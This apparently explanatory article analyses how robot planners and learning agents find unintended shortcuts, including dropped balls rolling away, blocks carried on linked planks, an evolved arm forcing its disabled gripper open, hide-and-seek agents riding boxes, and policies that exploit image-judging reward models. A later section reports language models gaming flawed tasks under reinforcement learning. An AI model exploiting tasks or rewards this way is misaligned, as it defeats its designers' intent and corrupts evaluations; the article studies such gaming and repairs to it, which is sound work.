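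Friction also determines how much the robot has to build. Suppose the robot has two cubes with 15 cm edges and a 40 cm plank. Leaning on one cube, the plank slopes at about 22 degrees, and a block slides down if its coefficient of friction is below 0.40. Leaning on a stack of two, the plank slopes at about 49 degrees, and the limit rises to 1.13. Between these limits, the arm must stack the cubes to make a working ramp, which is the skill Curtis and colleagues wanted Push-Away to share with their tower tasks. Below 0.40, the planner could skip the stacking, and above 1.13 it could not build a working ramp from these parts.

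### Settings the paper leaves open

Curtis and colleagues say that the block's friction was high, but they don't give its value, the height of the drop, the sizes of the objects or the time τ for which the simulator runs after each movement. τ matters because a slow ball may still be within r when the planner checks the state. The missing values may be in their released code, in the CuriousSamplePlanner repository.

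Their simulator's default settings would have favored the rolling ball. In the source code of Bullet 2.82, the default friction coefficient is 0.5 and the default rolling friction is 0. A copy of version 3.24 on the code-browsing site Rust Digger has the same defaults and also sets bounce to zero, as in the calculation above. A comment in that copy describes rolling friction as "useful to stop spheres rolling forever".

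In PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, a ball with these defaults would eventually stop. The PyBullet guide lists a default linear damping of 0.04, which slows every moving object a little. If this removes about 4 percent of the speed each second, a ball that starts at 0.99 m/s rolls roughly 25 m before it stops. A designer who never considered rolling resistance would therefore get a ball that rolls even farther than in the 5 m example.

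How the block slides depends on the friction coefficients of both surfaces. Bullet multiplies the two by default, according to a code excerpt posted in *Friction*, a thread on the simulator's forum. A block with a coefficient of 0.8 on a floor with the default 0.5 therefore has an effective coefficient of 0.4. It would slide about 12 cm after the drop instead of 6, and a 22-degree ramp would be steep enough for it to slide down. To get an effective 0.8, the designer would have to give the block a coefficient of 1.6 or raise the coefficients of the floor and the plank as well.

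With the high-friction block, the planner still built ramps in some runs, and it did so reliably after the researchers disabled linking. The effective friction must therefore have been low enough for the block to slide down a ramp made from the objects in the scene.

### A glancing contact or overlapping objects

Curtis and colleagues write that the planner dropped the ball "directly next to another object" to give it enough horizontal velocity. They describe the robot dropping the ball against a large block, which suggests an ordinary glancing contact. But if the planner chose a position where the ball slightly overlapped the block, the simulator would have pushed the two apart, and that push could also have sent the ball rolling without much of a fall.

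A common method of correcting overlaps gives the two objects a separating speed of

error reduction factor × depth of overlap ÷ length of a time step.

Bullet 2.82 sets the factor to 0.2 by default. PyBullet runs at 240 steps per second unless the user changes it. With an overlap of 2 cm, these two values would give a separating speed of

0.2 × 0.02 × 240 = 0.96 m/s,

almost the same as the glancing contact after a 0.2 m fall. PyBullet has an advanced option that corrects positions and velocities in separate stages, to prevent what its guide calls "huge penetration recovery forces". Motion-planning software can also reject a placement that overlaps another object. Whether either safeguard was active when the ball rolled away is not clear from the paper.

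The two explanations require different fixes. If the ball is glancing off the cube, the shortcut is physically realistic, since a real ball would do the same, and the designer has to change the task. If the push comes from overlapping objects, it is a simulator error, and swapping the ball for a block would only hide it. The block would get the same push but stop after 6 cm, and the error could reappear in another task with a rounder or more slippery object.

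A designer could tell a glancing contact from a push caused by overlap by lowering the drop, which reduces the speed from the contact but doesn't change the push. Shortening the time step would also test this because it strengthens the push, but according to PyBullet's guide, other settings, including the error reduction factor, may then need retuning.

### A comparison where pushing is possible or impossible

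Swapping a ball for a block changes the object's shape, its friction and the difficulty of the ramp at once. *KinDER* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of tasks that allow a cleaner comparison, part of a collection of 25 simulated environments for testing how well robots reason about physical constraints. In both tasks, a robot has to put a target block on a surface, and other blocks may be in the way.

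In Obstruction2D, the simulator tracks positions but not speeds or forces. If a movement would make two objects collide, the simulator undoes it, so the robot can't push obstacles and has to pick up each one and put it somewhere else. In DynObstruction2D, objects have speed, weight and friction. If there is enough space, the robot may be able to push the obstacles aside while it holds the target block. Huang and colleagues call this a shortcut and use the word approvingly, as do the researchers who taught a robot arm to slap a tower out of the way.

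Obstruction2D and DynObstruction2D have the same goal, and picking up the obstacles is a valid solution in both. In Push-Away, by contrast, a simulator without speeds or forces would have removed the intended solution too, because nothing would slide down a ramp. The two Obstruction tasks are not perfectly matched, because the robot grips objects with a vacuum in Obstruction2D and has two fingers in DynObstruction2D.

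Huang and colleagues tested 13 methods on DynObstruction2D with one obstacle, using 250 attempts for each. Some of the results were:

| Method | How it chooses movements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with hand-written skills | Combines prepared skills whose requirements and effects a person has listed | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 as planner, four versions | Writes a plan that uses prepared skills | 2–7% |
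| Model predictive control | Tries short series of small movements in the simulator and carries out the start of the best one | 41% |
| Fine-tuned π0.5 | Turns camera images into small movements, after training on demonstrations | 50% |
| Diffusion policy | Also learns small movements from demonstrations | 33% |
| PPO | Learns small movements by trial and error | 8% |

The methods that did best can make movements nobody prepared in advance, including pushes. If the planner's skills covered only picking and placing, it could not have used the shortcut. Chance doesn't explain the gap, since with 250 attempts it would typically shift these rates by only 2 or 3 percentage points. On a task where the robot puts an object on a shelf, the same planner succeeded every time, while model predictive control always failed and π0.5 succeeded in 2 percent of attempts. The planner is therefore not weak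 in general, and its trouble with DynObstruction2D fits the idea that pushing matters there.

But other differences between the methods could also explain the gap. Huang and colleagues report in their appendix that the planner stopped after ten outline plans or 60 seconds and tried at most three variants of each step. Model predictive control used the exact simulator to test ten candidate movements of 100 steps each before every action, and spent an average of 381 seconds per attempt, compared with 16 for the planner. π0.5 had learned from demonstrations of the task. The freedom to push is clearly not enough by itself, because PPO had it and did no better than the planner.

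Huang and colleagues found a stronger reason for doubt when they took the version of π0.5 trained with one obstacle and ran it with none. It succeeded in 52 percent of attempts, hardly more than the 50 percent with an obstacle. Removing the obstacle raised the diffusion policy's success rate only from 33 to 35 percent. About half of π0.5's attempts failed even when there was nothing to push, perhaps because grasping or placing the block is difficult in this simulator. The planner may have failed for the same reason. Running it without obstacles would help to settle this, but the published results don't include such a test.

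The planner's successful attempts took 69 steps on average, compared with 83 for π0.5 and 143 for model predictive control, but this may only mean that the planner solved the easiest arrangements. Some arrangements seem very easy. A reinforcement-learning method called SAC succeeded in about 1 percent of attempts, after an average of one step, so the target block must have started on the surface or almost on it in those attempts.

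Huang and colleagues did not include Obstruction2D among the eight environments in their main tests, and they do not report how often a successful robot pushed the obstacle, lifted it or found it already out of the way. To show that pushing explains the gap, researchers would have to run the same methods on both tasks, with the same gripper, and sort the successes by what happened to the obstacle. They could also give the planner a pushing skill and see whether its success rate rises.

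### When to change an object

Changing an object is a good repair when the shortcut depends on a property that the intended solution doesn't need. Rolling is such a property in Push-Away, because a block can slide down a ramp. High friction is less suitable because it makes both the ramp and the drop less effective. A designer could start with a block of ordinary friction and increase the friction only if drops still succeed too often. A designer could also keep the original idea of a ball rolling down a ramp and increase the ball's rolling friction.

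Whether the object can be changed also depends on the purpose of the task. Curtis and colleagues could choose any target that called for a ramp, but a company whose robot will handle real balls can't remove them from the test. If the company doesn't want the balls to roll away, it has to include that in the success condition or fit a rim around the table.

After the swap, the designer should build the intended solution by hand and check that it still works, with some margin. In the example above, a friction coefficient of 1.0 would stop a 45-degree ramp from working, and a planner that searched for ten million steps without finding a solution would look incapable when the problem was the task's design. The task also now requires a different solution, so results from before and after the swap are no longer comparable. If the planner needs ten times as many tries with the block as with the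 ball, that doesn't mean it has become worse.

Changing the object also changes which of the remaining solutions is easiest. High friction doesn't stop a planner from fixing the block to a plank and holding it out of reach, which was the next shortcut to appear.

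## Disabling an action, and why one repair can lead to another

The high-friction block no longer rolled out of reach, but the arm could still carry it there. In some runs the planner linked the block to a plank and turned the plank outward. After Curtis and colleagues disabled the link action, the planner reliably used ramps. Disabling the action worked in Push-Away, but in other experiments a robot or simulated agent got around a similar restriction.

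### Carrying the block out on a plank

A plan of this kind has up to three steps:

1. Put the block against one end of the plank.
2. Link the block to the plank.
3. Pick up the plank and put it down with the block's end pointing away from the arm.

Curtis and colleagues describe the link command in two slightly different ways. In the main text, the command moves the two objects into position before joining them, which would make the first step unnecessary. In the supplement, the command fails unless the objects already touch.

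The arm can't place the block beyond r, because the gripper would have to go there too. With the block on the plank, the gripper only needs to reach the plank.

Suppose the arm's reach is 80 cm and the plank is 40 cm long. The arm holds the plank by its middle, 65 cm from the base, and the block sits at one end, 20 cm from the gripper. If the plank points straight outward, the block is 65 + 20 = 85 cm from the base. The success condition compares squares, and 85² = 7,225 is greater than 80² = 6,400, so the task counts as solved. If the plank points sideways, the squared distance is only

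65² + 20² = 4,625,

which puts the block 68 cm from the base, still within reach.

For a plank turned by an angle φ away from straight outward, the condition is

65² + 20² + 2 × 65 × 20 × cos φ > 80².

This holds for any φ within about 47 degrees on either side, or roughly a quarter of all directions. If the gripper is 75 cm from the base, almost half of all directions work. The last step therefore needs little precision, and a random search over orientations would soon find one that works.

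### What else changed when linking was off

Disabling the link action ruled out every plan that fixes the block to the plank. But it also made the search smaller, which could have helped the planner find ramps even if the plank shortcut had never existed.

Curtis and colleagues give a formula for how many numbers the action network has to output. For k objects, each with d numbers for its position and orientation, it is

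k(k − 1)/2 + (d + 1)k + 2.

The first term has one entry for each pair of objects that the arm could link. For each object, the second has one entry for choosing to move it and d entries for where to put it. The last two entries are for choosing between linking and placing. With four objects and d = 6, the total is 6 + 28 + 2 = 36. Without linking, only the 28 entries in the second term are needed. The difference was larger in the actual code, where the researchers used k² entries for the pairs to simplify the programming, which makes 16 + 28 + 2 = 46 entries with linking.

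The number of outputs probably matters less than how the planner uses its tries. An untrained action network might choose linking about half the time, and most of those commands would fail because the objects don't touch. Training reduces these failed commands, since infeasible actions score zero for novelty. In the invented calculation from earlier, the planner needed about 200 tries to build a ramp. If half of those tries were link commands, removing them would cut the number to about 100.

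Linking also makes stacking less novel by comparison. The state has six link markers, and each new link changes one of them. The markers allow up to 2⁶ = 64 combinations, although many are physically impossible. The planner may therefore keep returning to an arrangement just because its set of links is unfamiliar. Disabling linking removes the markers from the state, so a stack of cubes stands out more.

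Blocking the shortcut could still explain the whole result. With the invented numbers, if the plank shortcut took two steps, each as hard as a ramp step, only 19 percent of runs would find the ramp first. If the shortcut became impossible and nothing else changed, every run would end in a ramp. A smaller search would matter more if the real ramp were so hard to find that many runs reached the limit of ten million macro-actions before finding it.

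To separate the two effects, a designer could compare three versions of the task:

- The link action works normally.
- The planner can still choose to link, but the command does nothing and uses up a try.
- The link action is absent, as in the published repair.

In the version with the useless link command, the plank shortcut is impossible, but the planner still wastes tries on linking. If this version produces ramps as reliably as the version without linking, blocking the shortcut was enough. If many of its runs reach the limit without a solution, the smaller search in the version without linking also mattered. To test the effect of novelty, the designer could add a version in which the command changes the marker without joining the objects.

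Curtis and colleagues report no experiment like this. About 60 runs of each version, sorted by type of solution, would be enough to reveal a large difference.

### When the link action has to stay

The same repair would ruin the bookshelf task, where the arm has to join two rods.

The repair also makes it harder to reuse what the planner has learned. The designer can transfer networks between tasks only if both tasks have the same number of inputs and outputs. An action network trained on the bookshelf task would have link entries with no counterpart in Push-Away without linking. The designer could keep the entries and ignore them, but then the planner would waste tries again.

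A narrower rule that only stops the arm from linking the object it has to move to anything else might work for both tasks. The arm could still join the rods, because its target is the book, but in Push-Away it could not fix the target block to the plank.

Neither the narrow rule nor the complete ban prevents the arm from resting the block loosely on the plank and carrying both. High friction even helps, because it keeps the block from sliding off a tilted plank. Curtis and colleagues don't mention this plan. Ramps appeared reliably, so carrying both was probably harder for the planner than it sounds, perhaps because the block fell off when the arm lifted the plank.

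### A gripper that opened without its motor

Disabling a command does not always prevent its effect. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes a 2015 experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues with a simulated robot arm and a small box on a table. The goal was to move the box to as many places on the table as possible. They used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that collects many different solutions rather than a single best one. With a working gripper, the arm learned to grasp the box and even throw it into a basket.

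The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close. They expected the arm to push the box around clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found the following movement:

1. The arm pushes the box toward its own base.
2. It moves the closed gripper closer to the base.
3. It sweeps the gripper quickly across the table and into the box. The impact forces the fingers apart, and they close around the box.
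4. It carries the box to a new position.

The researchers had removed the command for opening the gripper, but the fingers could still move if something pushed them hard enough. In Push-Away, by contrast, the link action's bond exists only when software adds it to the simulation. A collision can't create one, so removing the command prevents the bond completely. Before relying on this kind of repair, a designer should check whether anything else in the scene can produce the same effect.

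*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also describes a 1996 case in which the disabling was accidental. Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm to a point in mid-air, and a change to the simulator had completely disabled the arm's main motor. The arm still reached its targets by repeatedly turning its elbow slowly away from the target and whipping it back, so that inertia turned the whole robot.

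The researchers noticed the fault because evolution was taking five times as long as before. A designer who disables an action on purpose can watch for the same slowdown. If the program still succeeds but needs many more tries, it may have found another way to do what the action did.

### Riding boxes in hide-and-seek

Simulated agents playing hide-and-seek repeatedly restricted what their opponents could do. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents by reinforcement learning. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. All agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The scene contained boxes, walls and two movable ramps. The seekers could not move during a preparation phase at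 the start of each game.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to stop this by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box and ride the box to the shelter. They could do this because the movement action pushed an agent forward whether or not it stood on the ground. If the agent was holding the box under its feet, the box moved too. The hiders then learned to lock all the unused boxes before building their shelter.

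Locking a ramp stopped the seekers from moving it but not from climbing it, so they only needed another object to carry them the rest of the way. They began riding boxes about 270 million games after the ramp defence appeared. Anyone who stopped training halfway through that period would have concluded that locking the ramps solved the problem.

The hiders defended themselves with a move within the game, whereas Curtis and colleagues changed the task itself. Baker and colleagues could have prevented box riding more directly by making the movement action work only on the ground. They made a similar change for another problem by penalising agents that went too far outside the play area. Even so, they report that some hiders ran away from the area while shielding themselves with boxes. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, writes that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment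 or its physics.

### Do repairs run out?

In a small scene, new strategies might eventually run out. Baker and colleagues think their version of hide-and-seek probably has no further stages, because its few kinds of objects and actions limit the possible strategies. But they had earlier expected the ramp defence to be the last stage, so their later estimate deserves some caution.

A repair that works against one program may also fail against a more capable one. In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave reinforcement-learning agents nine flawed rewards across four simulations: road traffic, a response to COVID, blood-sugar control and a video game. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000 and measured how well each agent did on the true objective.

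In one traffic simulation, the true objective was to keep the average journey short, but the reward was based on average speed. Agents with small networks steered a car from a side road onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This raised the average speed because the highway traffic kept moving fast, but the stopped car never reached its destination.

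For five of the nine rewards, the true result got worse as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it dropped suddenly when the agents began behaving in a new way, so tests on a weaker agent would have given little warning.

Pan and colleagues also varied how precisely an agent could control a car's acceleration. Finer control left the flawed reward about the same but made the true result worse. This gives some support to restricting actions as a repair, though coarser control of acceleration is a much milder restriction than removing the link command.

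Newer studies of language models disagree about the effect of capability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially increased how often they exploited flawed tasks. Countermeasures applied during use reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. By contrast, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploited flawed rewards less but still did so. The models in both studies answered questions or carried out tasks on a computer rather than moving objects.

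Making a planner like the one in Push-Away more capable could help or hurt, depending on whether the remaining shortcuts are easier or harder to find than the ramp.

### When a model judges success from images

Push-Away has an exact test because the simulator supplies the block's position. Many real tasks have no such test, so researchers increasingly train robots with rewards from a model that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. Dharna and colleagues argue that large general-purpose models have not solved the older problems with rewards and can make them worse.

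The judging model makes some familiar mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model built for robotics. In one run, the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel. The last image showed the monkey still held above the towel, but the model scored the run 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opened a drawer as instructed, but the model gave it only 2 out of 5. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports on a policy trained on such scores to assemble a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

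In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a problem in which success and a particular kind of failure rise together. This is harder to notice than a reward that rises while success stays at zero. The task was for a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and opening the upper drawer instead counted as a wrong-object failure. They trained the policy with several rewards, including two models that judge images, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and an exact measurement from the simulator.

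Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

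Robometer scores a success above a wrong-object failure only 54 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. The usual measure of accuracy hides this problem because it averages over all failures, most of which made little progress and were easy to recognize. When we pick one success and one failure at random, Robometer gives the success the higher score 85 percent of the time. A researcher who looked only at the success rate would also miss the problem and think that training with Robometer had worked.

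Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the new frequency of each outcome is proportional to

old frequency × e^(score/β),

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original. Suppose the policy succeeds in 17 percent of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 14 percent and fails in other ways in 69 percent, with scores of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.1. For β = 0.5, the new frequencies are about 34, 25 and 41 percent. (These scores are invented.) Both drawer openings become more common at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though success has the highest score. An exact reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else would give 60, 7 and 33 percent.

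The deciding factor is whether a failure scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, and researchers can check this before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube while a decoy cube stood nearby. Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would increase the share of stacks made with the wrong cube. The share rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

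They also ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm, with 120 attempts for each type of training. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of attempts, the Robometer policies in 24.2 percent, and those trained on the simulator's measurement in 10.0 percent.

One possible repair is to require more confidence from the judging model. *VLAW* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of failures the model accepted. A higher threshold would not have solved the drawer problem, because in one set of attempts Robometer's success test accepted 89 percent of wrong-object failures and only 73 percent of real successes. Raising the threshold could therefore reject more successes than failures.

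Luo and colleagues instead corrected the images. They re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position, then used Robometer to score the new images. The upper drawer now appeared unmoved, so opening it earned nothing. This almost eliminated the rise in wrong-object failures in simulation. On the real robot, the wrong-object failure rate was 10.8 percent.

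However, a reward based on the corrected images cannot discourage damage to objects that the instruction doesn't mention. If the robot opened the right drawer but knocked over a glass on the way, the corrected images would still show the glass standing.

### A contest between a task designer and a solver

Since people overlook shortcuts, a program could look for them. Ghugare and colleagues suggest an adversarial game between a task designer and a task solver as future work for BuilderBench, because the benchmark has only 51 tasks and inventing new ones that are not trivial takes effort.

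The same idea could help with repairs. A solver would search a task for shortcuts, the designer would change an object, an action or the success condition, and the solver would try again. Hide-and-seek suggests that such a contest can reveal weaknesses in a task that its creators missed, but that it might have to run for a long time.

The game would need at least two safeguards. A designer program that scores points whenever the solver fails could produce impossible tasks, so it should have to demonstrate a solution to each one. A person would also have to check the solver's successes, because the game cannot determine whether holding a block out on a plank is a clever use of a tool or a way around the task.

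### Comparing the three repairs

A designer who finds an unwanted route can change an object, remove an action or add to the success condition. In Push-Away, the options look like this:

| Repair | What it closes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the ball with a high-friction block | Letting the target roll away | The ramp must be steeper | Carrying the block, whether linked to a plank or resting on one |
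| Remove the link action | Every plan that needs a rigid bond | The arm can't build tools from joined parts | Dropping a ball, or carrying a loose block |
| Require that the target is not linked to anything | Ending with the block fixed to the plank | The planner still spends tries on linking | Dropping a ball, or carrying a loose block |

Removing an action is the simplest repair if the intended solution doesn't need it and nothing else can produce its effect. Both are probably true of the link action in Push-Away. But in the 2015 experiment, something else could produce the effect of the gripper command, and in the bookshelf task, the intended solution needs the link action.

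Adding a rule to the success condition is better than disabling the action when the action has legitimate uses and the final state shows what went wrong. Some newer benchmarks already check more than the final position. *Embodied Playground* (2026), for example, uses a separate evaluator to check whether the robot reached the goal, followed the task's rules and acted in a physically valid way. Such an evaluator could include a rule against linking the target. But someone has to think of the problem before they can write the rule, and a rule that only rejects finished solutions does not guide the planner toward a ramp.

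Changing an object works well against a shortcut that depends on the object's shape, but this repair is the easiest to undo by accident. If a colleague later put the ball back to make the ramp easier, the dropped-ball shortcut would return. Disabling the link action would not block it, because the shortcut never used that action.

A designer can guard against this by saving every shortcut as a list of macro-actions and replaying them all after each change. For Push-Away, the collection would start with the dropped ball and the plank. A replay takes seconds, but it tests only the saved plans. A small change in position could make an old plan fail while a similar one still works, so the designer should also repeat the search and sort the new solutions.
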